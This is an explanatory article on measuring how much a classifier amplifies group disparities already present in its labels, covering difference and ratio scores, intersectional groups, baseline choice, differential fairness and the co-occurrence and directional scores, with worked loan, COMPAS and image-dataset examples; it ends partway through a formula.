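# Measuring whether a classifier amplifies the bias in its data: bias amplification metrics and differential fairness

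## What it means for a classifier to amplify bias

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. For example, it may return "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or "painting" or "not painting" for a photograph. Developers usually train a classifier by giving a learning algorithm a large set of past cases, each with a recorded answer, called the label. The classifier's own answers are called predictions, and the algorithm adjusts the classifier until they match the labels about as well as it can manage. Developers then test the classifier by comparing its predictions with the labels on held-out cases, which they kept out of the training.

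The labels in training data often differ between groups of people. A lender's files may show more approvals for men than for women, for good reasons or bad. A classifier trained on those files can reproduce the difference, shrink it or enlarge it, and enlarging it is called bias amplification. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that amplifies bias as one that predicts certain things more often for some groups than its training data would suggest. A lender who finds a gap between men and women in the predictions will want to know how much of it was already in the files and how much the classifier added. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) points out that the dataset alone cannot be blamed for the added part.

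Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, trained an off-the-shelf model on about 2.86 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to recommend approval or denial. Lenders had already declined Black applicants more often than white applicants in similar circumstances, and the model's recommendations widened that gap.

### A loan classifier and 920 people

The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to learn on an example. The figures are invented. A lender has trained a classifier to approve or refuse loans and checks it on 920 held-out people. The label is 1 if the lender's records count the person as a good candidate for a loan, and 0 otherwise; the prediction is 1 if the classifier approves. (What stands behind such a label, a repayment history or some loan officer's old decision, matters a great deal for what the result means. It makes no difference to the arithmetic.)

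A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, across which one compares outcomes. Some laws specify these attributes. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among others, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The lender here considers two attributes, sex and ethnic group (A or B). An intersectional group consists of people who share the same value on every attribute considered, so there are four such groups. A group's positive rate is the share of its members with a label of 1, or with a prediction of 1.

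| Intersectional group | People | Positive labels | Positive predictions | Positive rate in labels | Positive rate in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men of A | 400 | 200 | 220 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Women of A | 300 | 120 | 111 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Men of B | 200 | 70 | 60 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Women of B | 20 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The classifier gives 393 approvals in total, about the same as the 395 positive labels in the records, but it distributes approvals differently across groups. Men of A get 20 more approvals than they have positive labels, and everyone else together gets 22 fewer.

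A disparity is a difference or a ratio between the positive rates of two groups. Take sex first. The 600 men have 270 positive labels, a rate of 0.450, and the 320 women have 125, a rate of 0.391, which puts the gap in the labels at 0.059. In the predictions the men's rate is 280/600, or 0.467, the women's is 113/320, or 0.353, and the gap is 0.114. Bias amplification in its simplest form is the second gap minus the first:

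$$\text{amplification} = (\hat p_{\text{men}} - \hat p_{\text{women}}) - (p_{\text{men}} - p_{\text{women}})$$

where $p$ is a positive rate in the labels and $\hat p$ the same rate in the predictions. Here it comes to 0.054 before rounding, and the classifier has nearly doubled the gap it found. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, use exactly this subtraction to check automated scoring of school science answers, with English learner status as the protected attribute and a high score as the outcome coded 1.

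A positive value means that the classifier widened the gap in the direction it already had. A value of zero means only that the predictions are as biased as the labels, which Hall and colleagues distinguish from being unbiased. A negative value usually means that the classifier reduced the disparity, but it can also mean that the classifier reversed the disparity and made it larger. For example, if the classifier had approved women at a rate 0.20 above men's, the score would be −0.259. It is therefore safer to report the two gaps next to the score.

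*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the comparison of bias in a training set with bias in a model's output. In its example, women were 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the predictions. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) built a version of this comparison on differential fairness, which compares every intersectional group with every other.

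### Differences and ratios can disagree

The ratio of women's positive rate to men's is 0.87 in the labels and 0.76 in the predictions. Under the "80% rule", a US regulatory guideline, a ratio below 0.8 for a favorable outcome counts as evidence of adverse impact on the disadvantaged group. This lender's records therefore pass the rule for sex, but its classifier's predictions fail it.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used ratios to measure bias in data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They took COMPAS's own rating, high risk or low risk, as the label and trained a simple statistical model on the dataset. The ratio between the groups was 0.48 in the labels and 0.37 in the model's predictions. Equivalently, Black defendants went from 2.07 times to 2.66 times as likely as others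 to be classified as high risk. They report this change as a fall of 10.66 points in the ratio, a 20.58% increase in its distance from 1, and a 28.5% increase in relative risk. A percentage increase in bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantity it refers to.

The difference between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can disagree about whether a classifier amplifies bias. Suppose a stricter classifier lowers the positive rate from 0.50 to 0.20 for men and from 0.40 to 0.12 for women. The difference narrows from 0.10 to 0.08, but women's rate falls from 80% of men's to 60%, so the bias has shrunk by the first measure and grown by the second. Neither result is a mistake, so evaluators should choose a measure before seeing the results.

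### What a comparison by sex leaves out

The sex gap of 0.114 hides how far the positive rate fell for women of B, from 0.25 to 0.10. This is because 300 of the 320 women belong to A, and their rate fell only from 0.40 to 0.37.

How little of this reaches the total is easy to check. Had the classifier given women of B all five of the approvals that the labels would give them, the sex gap in the predictions would be 0.104. Had it refused all twenty, the gap would be 0.120. Everything that could plausibly happen to this group fits into about a hundredth and a half on the scale of the comparison by sex. A comparison by ethnic group does not rescue them either: that gap grows from 0.116 to 0.191, but men of B are ten times as numerous and carry most of it. Setting women of B directly against men of A gives 0.25 in the labels and 0.45 in the predictions, an amplification of 0.20, almost four times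 the figure for sex. (The fall for women of B is three decisions among twenty people, which is thin evidence. That is a reason to be careful with the number, and a poor reason not to compute it.)

Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that a classifier can look fair on each attribute separately but be unfair to groups defined by combinations of attributes. For example, suppose men and women are each split between groups A and B, giving four subgroups of equal size. The classifier approves 60% of men in A and women in B, but only 40% of women in A and men in B. The approval rate is then 50% for men, women, A and B alike, so both single-attribute gaps are zero.

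Comparing groups only by their overall rates can also identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. Foulds and colleagues give a university admissions example, adapted from a well-known medical dataset, in which applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate than applicants of gender B within each of two races (93% against 87%, and 73% against 69%) but at a lower rate overall (78% against 83%). This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because three quarters of the gender A applicants belong to the race with the lower admission rate.

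### Amplification, parity and error rates

Most measures of group fairness don't account for bias already in the data. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, so a lender should approve about the same share of men as of women, whatever the labels. Amplification is a weaker test because it measures only what the classifier adds to the gap in the labels.

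The difference between zero amplification and parity is clearest for a classifier that makes no errors. On the 920 people, it would approve exactly those with positive labels, so its sex gap would be 0.059, its amplification would be zero, and it would violate parity. To reach parity by raising women to the men's rate of 0.45, it would have to approve 144 women when only 125 have a positive label, which means at least 19 errors. Wang and Russakovsky consider amplification's compatibility with perfect accuracy a merit, but this depends on trusting the labels. Foulds and colleagues call their own amplification measure "more politically conservative" than differential fairness, because it does not try to correct unfairness already in the data.

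Another family of measures compares error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with label 0 whom the classifier marks 1, and the true positive rate is the share of people with label 1 whom it marks 1. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same in every group. Although these measures do use the labels, they may not detect amplification on their own.

Wang and Russakovsky give an example where these approaches fall short. A classifier decides whether the person in an image is painting. Of 40 women, 30 are painting; of 40 men, 10 are. The positive rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and a classifier trained on such images is likely to rely on this association and label too many women as painting. Consider two cases in which it labels every man correctly. In the first, it labels only 20 women as painting and misses 10 who are, so the gap between women and men shrinks from 0.50 to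 0.25. In the second, it labels all 40 women as painting, and the gap grows to 0.75.

| Measure | Under-prediction: 20 of 40 women | Over-prediction: 40 of 40 women |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, gap between women and men | 0 | 1.00 |
| True positive rate, gap between women and men | 0.33 | 0 |
| Accuracy, gap between women and men | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Amplification | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The false positive gap does not detect the under-prediction, and the true positive gap does not detect the over-prediction. Accuracy reflects both errors but does not distinguish them, although one classifier has halved the association between women and painting and the other has strengthened it by half. A fourth measure that Wang and Russakovsky plot, accuracy averaged over the classes and then over the groups, does not distinguish them either. Only bias amplification changes sign, from negative for the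 first classifier to positive for the second.

The error rates in the first two rows, read together, distinguish these cases because each classifier errs in only one direction. Real classifiers make both kinds of error, so the net effect depends on how many people each kind affects. Wang and colleagues give an identity that relates the measures. Within any group, the positive rate in the predictions minus the positive rate in the labels equals the share of the whole group that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives (people with label 1 whom the classifier marks 0). Amplification is the difference in this net shift between two groups.

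If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, its predicted gap equals the gap in the labels multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. That factor is never above 1, so equalized odds rules out amplification, at least when bias is measured as a difference. With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the lender's sex gap would shrink from 0.059 to 0.042.

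A classifier can make errors without amplifying bias, because the errors can cancel out. For example, a loan classifier might be right about every man but wrongly approve 30 women and wrongly refuse 30 others. Women's positive rate is then the same as in the data, so amplification is zero, even though the classifier refused 24% of the women who should have had a loan.

COMPAS shows that a classifier can have low amplification and still make unequal errors. Wang and Russakovsky compared its risk scores with records of who went on to reoffend. At almost every threshold for "high risk", they found amplification close to zero but a large gap in false positive rates between two racial groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report a seemingly conflicting result from the same source of data, but they tested a new model against COMPAS's ratings, while Wang and Russakovsky tested COMPAS itself against records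 of reoffending. The two analyses therefore subtract different baselines from different predictions.

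## Deciding whether the data are a fit baseline

An amplification score is the disparity in a classifier's predictions minus the disparity in a baseline set of labeled data, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the classifier. Evaluators often use whatever labels are available, but a different baseline can double the score or change its sign even when the classifier stays the same.

### Training labels or test labels

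Zhao and colleagues took their baseline from the training labels. They counted how often each activity appeared with a man and with a woman in the training images, then counted again in the trained model's annotations of a fresh set of images. They didn't use correct labels for the fresh set, which is convenient because labels cost money and nobody has checked the predictions of a system in use. But they had to assume that the fresh images follow the same distribution as the training images.

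If the assumption fails, the shift passes for amplification. Suppose the lender's training files held as many men of B as men of A, with the women divided as they are among the 920, and suppose each of the four groups had exactly the positive rate it has in the test data. The men's rate in the files is then 0.425 instead of 0.450, and the sex gap is 0.034 instead of 0.059. Against this baseline the classifier's score rises from 0.054 to 0.079. Even a classifier that made no errors on the 920 people would score 0.025, purely because men of B have become rarer among the applicants. The score has two parts:

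$$\hat g - g_{\text{train}} = (\hat g - g_{\text{test}}) + (g_{\text{test}} - g_{\text{train}})$$

where $\hat g$ is the gap in the predictions and $g$ the gap in the labels. The first bracket is what the classifier adds for these people. The second is the shift, which can also be negative and hide amplification. Someone without test labels sees only the total.

With test labels as the baseline, the second bracket drops out. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, studied how deleting most of a neural network's weights to reduce the computation it needs affects bias. They compared the predicted attributes of celebrity photographs with the recorded attributes of the same photographs, because this separates the model's effect from that of the data and still works when the test set differs from the training set. They used the training data only to determine which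 direction counts as amplification. If wearing earrings is correlated with being a woman in the training data, for example, bias is amplified when women make up a larger share of the predicted earring-wearers than of the recorded ones. Wang and Russakovsky use the training data and test labels in the same way.

Foulds and colleagues likewise measure bias in the labels and in the classifier's predictions on the same dataset. That dataset should be held out from training, because a flexible model can reproduce its training labels almost perfectly. Its amplification on the training data would then be close to zero, however much it amplifies bias among new applicants.

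Using test labels doesn't make shifts harmless, though. The lender's files might be ten years old and have a sex gap of 0.114, while the gap among good candidates has since narrowed to 0.059. A classifier that carried the old gap forward unchanged would score zero against the training labels and 0.054 against the test labels. The second figure is the one that matters to today's applicants, because they face a wider gap than their own records justify, but the remedy is newer data, not a different algorithm. An evaluator who has both sets of labels should therefore report the gap in the training labels, the test labels and the predictions.

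The test set also does not always represent the people on whom the classifier will be used. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) argues that randomly selected test data may not reflect the true population, and cites work on distribution shifts that make a model unfair in use even though it seemed fair in testing.

### Labels that record the wrong thing

All of these baselines treat a match with the labels as the ideal. Wang and Russakovsky state that they assume the ground truth exists and is known. This is reasonable for photographs, since two images with the same pixels should get the same label. They also consider bot detection on social media a suitable setting, with region of origin as the protected attribute.

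Loan data are harder to judge as a baseline. Suppose the lender's labels are old decisions by loan officers, and the officers turned away 25 women who would have repaid. The women's positive rate should then be 150/320, or 0.469, which is above the men's 0.450. Measured against the corrected labels, the classifier's amplification is 0.132 rather than 0.054, so using the original labels as the baseline leaves out more than half of the harm. Repayment records would be better labels, but they would be incomplete because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

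The best-known case is COMPAS, where Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification but a large gap in false positive rates between groups. The low amplification did not surprise them, because the tool's designers had calibrated it by group, so that people with the same score have about the same rate of recorded reoffending in each group.

A made-up example with two groups of 1,000 people shows how the two findings fit together. Police rearrest 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. The tool flags 500 and 300 people as high risk, respectively, and 70% of the flags are right in both groups. The share of people flagged equals the share rearrested in each group, so amplification is zero. But the tool wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in the first group who are not rearrested (30%), and only 90 of the 700 in the second (13%). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016)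 shows that such gaps in error rates follow directly when an instrument without predictive bias is used on groups with different recorded rates of reoffending.

Zero amplification is therefore no evidence that the label is sound. Nor is the gap in false positive rates a test of the label, since it depends on the same label. In COMPAS, the label is whether a person was arrested again within two years. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023) object in *Differential Fairness* that this conflates arrests with crimes and so builds bias in policing into the label. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai blame the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. They add that designers face a trade-off, because arrests for violent offenses are more meaningful data but arrests for any offense are more plentiful.

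Some criminologists regard arrests for violence as a measure of offending with almost no racial bias. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) argues that this view needs evidence and tests it using police reports from 16 US states on violent offenses between 2007 and 2016.

Data-processing mistakes can also distort the rate of positive labels. The news organization ProPublica published the COMPAS data that many researchers now use. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica applied a two-year cutoff to people who had not reoffended but forgot to apply it to people who had, so it kept too many reoffenders. The paper calculates that this mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1% but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. The mistake is a particular problem for measuring bias amplification because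 the extra people all have label 1, so they inflate the positive rate in the labels, which is the baseline. They don't affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with label 0.

Wang and Russakovsky conclude that nobody should call a risk tool fair just because it shows no bias amplification. They add that one might argue such a tool is necessarily unfair, since it perpetuates the biases in its training data.

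### One model, four baselines

Sometimes there are no correct labels, and the evaluator has to invent a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky tested what difference the choice of baseline makes, using FitBERT, a 2019 fill-in-the-blanks tool built on the language model BERT. They combined two verb forms with ten common adjectives to make 20 templates for sentences such as "she was a new cook", and ran each template with 32 occupations. In one direction, they fixed the occupation and recorded the probability the model gave each pronoun. In the other, they fixed the pronoun and recorded the probability of each occupation.

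The score for the first direction, task-to-attribute, measures how much more strongly the model associates an occupation with the pronoun that is already associated with it in the baseline. The researchers computed this score four times from the same kind of output, changing only the source of the baseline.

| Baseline | Occupation to pronoun | Pronoun to occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
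| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 ± 0.015 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| Word counts in English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 | −0.000 ± 0.004 |
| US labor statistics for 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

With two pronouns, the model amplifies bias by 0.137 against equal shares and reduces it by 0.125 against the labor market. The arithmetic is simple. Say the model gives "he" a probability of 0.70 for an occupation in which 95% of workers are men. Against equal shares that is 0.20 too much, and against the statistics it is 0.25 too little. (The scores in the last column are small partly because each pronoun's probability spreads over 32 occupations. Wang and Russakovsky warn against comparing the two directions with each other.)

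They also warn against taking the negative score as evidence that the model is unbiased. FitBERT favors "he" overall, which counts as amplification in occupations that men dominate and as a reduction in occupations that women dominate, so the two partly cancel in the average.

The Wikipedia row has a separate problem because its counts record which gendered words occur near an occupation, so "She went to see the doctor" adds a female doctor even though "she" isn't the doctor. FitBERT is an old model, but its age doesn't change the lesson that the score depends on the baseline. Changing the baseline alone moved the score by 0.26.

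With a baseline of equal shares, measuring amplification also becomes a test of parity again. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) describes amplification as a notion of bias that does not depend on a prior idea of fairness as parity. This is true of the formula but much less true of the choice of baseline, because the evaluator who chooses it decides which disparities to accept.

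### Whether a disparity in the data is already unfair

Researchers disagree about how much to forgive, even when the labels are accurate. Foulds and colleagues describe the two sides as infra-marginality and intersectionality.

Infra-marginality started as a technical problem with the outcome test for discrimination, which compares how often decisions succeed across groups. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender seems to have held them to a higher standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* why this inference can fail. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and the approved applicants all have a 95% chance in one group and an 82% chance in the other. Repayment rates will differ by 13 points even though the lender applied the same standard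 to everyone. Discrimination would show at the threshold, but the average reflects people well above it. The paper also found that the problem can mislead in practice, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word more broadly. They also use it for the philosophy that differences in merit or risk between groups are legitimate grounds for different outcomes, and that a system is biased only if its disparities exceed those already in society. Amplification scores fit this philosophy, but one can accept the statistical point about outcome tests without accepting the philosophy.

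The practical argument for this side is that enforcing parity can make other outcomes worse. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to estimate the effects of requiring courts to satisfy common fairness definitions when deciding whom to detain. Under these requirements, released defendants would commit more violent crime than under a rule that considers only public safety, and courts would detain some low-risk people. The estimates come from a model of recorded violent reoffending, so they are only as reliable as those records.

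Intersectionality, a term Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in the 1980s, is a framework from legal and feminist scholarship. It grew out of the observation that racism and sexism together harm Black women more than the sum of their separate effects. Islam and colleagues use it to argue that differences in merit and risk are real but frequently result from racism, inherited poverty and mass incarceration. Their example is a classifier that predicts students' grades for college admissions. Poverty, chronic stress and poor access to healthcare lower the grades of some groups, so allocating places by predicted grades may be unfair even if the predictions are accurate. They reason that if potential is about equal across groups, parity is usually the right target.

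People's choices can be a legitimate source of disparity in the data. For example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men at Berkeley in the 1970s because they applied more often to selective departments.

Even if the two sides agree on every number in the lender's table, they disagree about how much of the gap in the labels comes from injustice and whether this lender should be the one to make up for it. Islam and colleagues say that the infra-marginal view assumes a level playing field. I think that is too strong, because its defenders can admit that the field is uneven and still hold that a loan someone cannot repay does that person no good. But they cannot defend labels that misstate the risk, such as arrests that reflect where police patrol, because their argument covers only real differences between groups.

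*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) offers a middle way between the two. An expert draws a diagram of how the protected attribute comes to affect the label, and judges each path fair or unfair. The fairest model is then the one that would predict best on a hypothetical dataset without the unfair paths. The lender might keep the path through income and remove the one through neighborhood. People can still disagree, but they will be disagreeing about specific paths in the diagram. The judgments can also be badly wrong. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender discriminates by refusing certain neighborhoods. An analyst who adjusts for neighborhood will find no discrimination, because the adjustment treats the lender's method of discriminating as a legitimate reason for refusal.

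### Reporting both figures

For evaluators who can't settle the dispute, Foulds and colleagues propose reporting two figures. They measure disparity by differential fairness, ε, the largest absolute log ratio between any two intersectional groups' probabilities of the same outcome. For the lender, the extreme groups are men of A and women of B. The labels give ε_data = ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.69 and the predictions give ε_model = ln(0.55/0.10) = 1.70, a difference of 1.01. The unfairness is 1.70 if none of the disparity in the labels is legitimate and 1.01 if all of it is. Foulds and colleagues informally call these figures "upper and lower bounds".

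It is worth checking when this holds. Take one pair of groups, and let $d$ be the log ratio in the labels, $m$ the log ratio in the predictions and $f$ the log ratio that would be fair. The unfairness is the distance between $m$ and $f$. If the fair ratio lies somewhere between parity and the labels, and the predictions go beyond the labels in the same direction, then

$$0 \le f \le d \le m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m - d \;\le\; |m - f| \;\le\; m$$

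and the proposal works. It works for the lender's extreme pair: men of A are 5.5 times as likely as women of B to get approval, the labels account for a factor of at most 2, and a factor of at least 2.75 remains.

Outside these conditions the bounds can fail. Foulds and colleagues trained one classifier toward parity on Adult, a dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census, and got an ε_model of 0.43 and a difference of −0.95. Unfairness cannot be negative, so the lower bound of −0.95 indicates only that the classifier did not amplify bias. Someone who thought the disparities in the data entirely legitimate, and wanted decisions to match them, could complain of a departure of about 0.95, which exceeds the upper bound of 0.43.

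A classifier that reverses the disparity is a worse case. Suppose the positive rates for two groups are 0.50 and 0.25 in the labels but 0.25 and 0.50 in the predictions. Since ε has no sign, it is 0.69 for both the labels and the predictions, and the difference is zero. With $m = -0.69$ and $f$ anywhere from 0 to 0.69, the unfairness lies between 0.69 and 1.39, so the "upper bound" ε_model is actually a lower bound here.

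*OxonFair* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for measuring and enforcing fairness, reports that directly minimizing a signed amplification score produces classifiers with a strong bias in a new direction. The toolkit instead minimizes the absolute value of the score for each group.

The upper bound also assumes that fairness never requires more than parity. In the example of the 25 wrongly refused women, the fair rate for women was higher than the men's, so parity would still have been unfair to them. Islam and colleagues accept a related criticism, that parity may not do enough to correct structural oppression. The two figures are therefore useful provided that one also reports the underlying rates and checks which group has the higher rate in each.

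### Which attributes, and who has been left out

The baseline also depends on which groups the evaluator compares. On the COMPAS data, Foulds and colleagues obtained an ε of 0.10 for race, 0.93 for sex and 1.32 for the two together, so an evaluator who looked only at race would have found near parity. On the Adult data, ε ranged from 0.22 for nationality to 1.98 for race, sex and nationality combined. Values of ε, including ε_data and ε_model, are therefore comparable only if they are computed over the same attributes.

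Small categories have noisy rates, so researchers commonly merge them. Islam and colleagues merged "Asian" and "Native American" into "other" in COMPAS. In Adult, they merged "Native American" into "other" and reduced nationality to US or non-US. In a set of 2.33 million US mortgage applications, they put American Indian, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants into one category.

The rate of a merged group is an average of the rates inside it, so merging can lower ε but never raise it. Merging can either raise or lower the measured amplification, however, because it can reduce the ε of the predictions and the ε of the labels by different amounts. Suppose "other" consists of two groups of 100 people each, with positive rates of 0.60 and 0.20 in the labels and 0.70 and 0.10 in the predictions. The merged rate is 0.40 in both the labels and the predictions, so an audit of the merged group would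 not show that the classifier widened the gap between the two groups from 0.40 to 0.60.

Leaving out small groups has a similar effect. Iofinova and colleagues skip any pairing of attribute and identity that is very rare, for example with fewer than ten cases in the test data. That is sensible when averaging over many photograph attributes, but the lender has only five women of B with positive labels, so the same rule would remove the group whose positive rate falls most. It is better to publish the counts for every group, including those too small to support a conclusion, and to say which categories went into "other".

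The protected attribute is often missing from the data. Islam and colleagues dropped mortgage applicants who had not declared theirs, which is safe only if those applicants resemble the rest. For one of their image sets, Zhao and colleagues inferred gender by searching captions for the words "man" and "woman", and discarded images whose captions mentioned both. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses probabilities of group membership in place of recorded membership.

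When a lender guesses people's sex, 10% of those it takes for men might be women, and 10% of those it takes for women might be men. If these mistakes are unrelated to labels or predictions, the sex gaps in both shrink to 80% of their true size, and the measured amplification falls from 0.054 to 0.043. But the mistakes may not be random. If an analyst guesses ethnic group from neighborhood and the classifier also relies on neighborhood, the predictions can follow the guess more closely than the labels do. Part of the measured amplification will then come from the guessing.

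Wang and Russakovsky would avoid predicting sensitive attributes in nearly all applications, but they want these attributes recorded for measurement, ideally as disclosed by the people themselves. The classifier doesn't need this information. The lender could ask a sample of applicants for their sex and ethnic group and use the answers only in the audit, not in the loan decision.

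## Scores based on how often groups and labels occur together

Subtracting one gap from another is enough when a lender makes one kind of decision about men and women. But an image classifier may have hundreds of labels, and a list of hundreds of gaps is hard to use, so researchers built scores that combine them. The oldest are co-occurrence scores, which need only counts of how often each group appears with each label in the baseline and in the predictions.

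### The score from 2017

Zhao and colleagues start from a group's share of a label. Let $c(o,g)$ be the number of images in which label $o$ appears with a person from group $g$. The bias score is

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

If women appear in 66 of every 100 cooking images, then $b(\text{cooking}, \text{woman})$ is 0.66. This is the share of cooks who are women, not the positive rate, which is the share of women who cook. Several of the score's problems come from this difference.

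The next step picks out the pairs that may be biased. If the groups split a label evenly, each would have a share of $1/|G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of groups, so 0.5 for men and women. Only pairs with a larger share in the training data count. For these, the score subtracts the training share $b^*$ from the share in the predictions $\tilde b$, adds up the results and divides by the number of labels $|O|$:

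$$\text{mean amplification} = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{g} \; \sum_{o:\, b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \left[\tilde b(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\right]$$

With two groups, each label contributes one pair (or none, if the split is exactly even).

Zhao and colleagues first applied the score to imSitu, a collection of photographs of activities, each labeled with a verb and with who is performing it. They dropped verbs that people rarely perform, such as "wagging", which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images. Their model predicted the verb and the person's gender jointly, so it could learn that certain verbs go with women. Mean amplification was 0.050 on the development images and 0.042 on the test images. Fewer than half of the verbs showed any amplification, but it was stronger for verbs that were already skewed in the training data, averaging 0.072 for those with a share above 0.7 for either gender. The cooking example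 given earlier comes from this experiment. The shift was even larger for serving, where men made up 40% of the people in the training images and 12% in the predictions.

The second experiment used COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, and 66 objects that often appear with people. The paper's text gives a mean amplification of 0.036, while its results table gives 0.032 for the development images and 0.040 for the test images. Keyboards and computer mice already appeared mostly with men in the data, and in the model's predictions the share appearing with men was more than ten percentage points higher for each object.

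Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the amplification without retraining the model. Their method adjusts the predictions for the whole test set at once, requiring men's share of each verb or object to stay within 0.05 of its value in the training data. The algorithm predicts every image, checks which shares fall outside that range, penalizes the combinations responsible and predicts again, up to 100 times. On the test images, this cut amplification by 40.5% on imSitu, from 0.042 to 0.025, and by 47.5% on COCO, from 0.040 to 0.021, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, men's predicted share rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data.

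*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) later tested the method on a different image model, with worse results. (This is Dora Zhao; the 2017 paper is Jieyu Zhao's.) On COCO, the method raised the 2017 score, which it is meant to reduce, from −0.006 to 0.038. On imSitu, it lowered the score from 0.025 to −0.014, but the model's average precision fell from 67% to 55%.

The score also depends on whether it is computed from the model's top choices or from its probabilities. Suppose 66% of the cooking images in the training data show women, and a model gives every cooking image a 66% probability of showing a woman. Its probabilities match the training data, but if it must choose the likelier gender, it will label every cook a woman. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) found a mean amplification on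 imSitu of 0.097 in the model's top choices and 0.032 in its probabilities. Much of the amplification there, though not all of it, therefore comes from forcing the model to choose.

### Three faults in the 2017 score

Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in this score and illustrated them with counts small enough to check by hand. First, the score includes only positive correlations. For example, with three groups, a classifier could get everyone in group 1 right, give the label to nobody in group 2 and give it to everyone in group 3.

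| Group | Label 0 | Label 1 | Predicted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Group 2 had the lowest rate of positive labels, and the classifier makes no positive predictions for it. But the score uses only group 1, because it is the only group with more than a third of the positive labels. Group 1 has 40 of the 70 positive labels and 40 of the 70 positive predictions, so the score is zero.

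Even with only groups 1 and 2, classifiers that widen the gap between the groups' positive rates by the same amount can get different scores. A classifier that classifies group 1 correctly but gives nobody in group 2 the label scores 40/40 − 40/50, or 0.2. Another that classifies group 2 correctly but gives everyone in group 1 the label scores 50/60 − 40/50, or about 0.033. Both make ten errors and widen the gap from 0.6 to 0.8.

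Worse, unequal group sizes can make the score show a decrease in bias when the classifier has amplified it. Suppose group 1 has 60 people with label 0 and 30 with label 1, and group 2 has 10 and 20. Label 1 is twice as common in group 2, at 67% against 33%. But group 1 is three times as large and has 30 of the 50 positive labels, so the label counts as biased toward group 1. If a classifier then gives label 1 to everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1, the most amplification possible with these data, group 1's share of the positive labels drops from 0.6 to 0, and the score is −0.6.

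This happens whenever a group's share of a label lies between $1/|G|$ and its share of all the people. COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women, and men appear in 56% of the images with ovens. Because this is over half, the 2017 score treats ovens as a male object, although men are less likely than women to appear with one. The model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, and the score for ovens was −0.10.

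The remaining fault concerns direction. In COCO the share of keyboards appearing with men rose from 0.70 in the labels to 0.83 in the predictions. Either the model sees a man and imagines a keyboard, or it sees a keyboard and assumes the person is a man. The 2017 score uses the predicted object and the predicted gender together, so it cannot separate these. Wang and Russakovsky separated them by holding one side at its true value. Among images that really showed men, the model predicted keyboards less often than it should have (0.20% against 0.32%). Among images that really had keyboards, it predicted a man 78% of the time when 70% would have been right. The fault therefore lay with the gender predictions, and work on the object detector would have been wasted. (The overall COCO figure also turned out to be very sensitive to the threshold for predicting "man".)

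### The directional score

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement includes every pair of group and label, tests for correlation properly and computes the two directions separately:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow} = \frac{1}{|G||O|} \sum_{g,o} \left[ y_{go}\,\Delta_{go} + (1 - y_{go})(-\Delta_{go}) \right]$$

The switch $y_{go}$ is 1 if group and label occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if $P(g,o) > P(g)P(o)$, and 0 otherwise. For a label that is more common than average in the group, a rise counts as amplification. For one that is less common, a fall does. $\Delta_{go}$ is the change, and it has two forms:

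$$\Delta_{go} = \begin{cases} P(\hat o \mid g) - P(o \mid g) & \text{attribute to task} \\ P(\hat g \mid o) - P(g \mid o) & \text{task to attribute} \end{cases}$$

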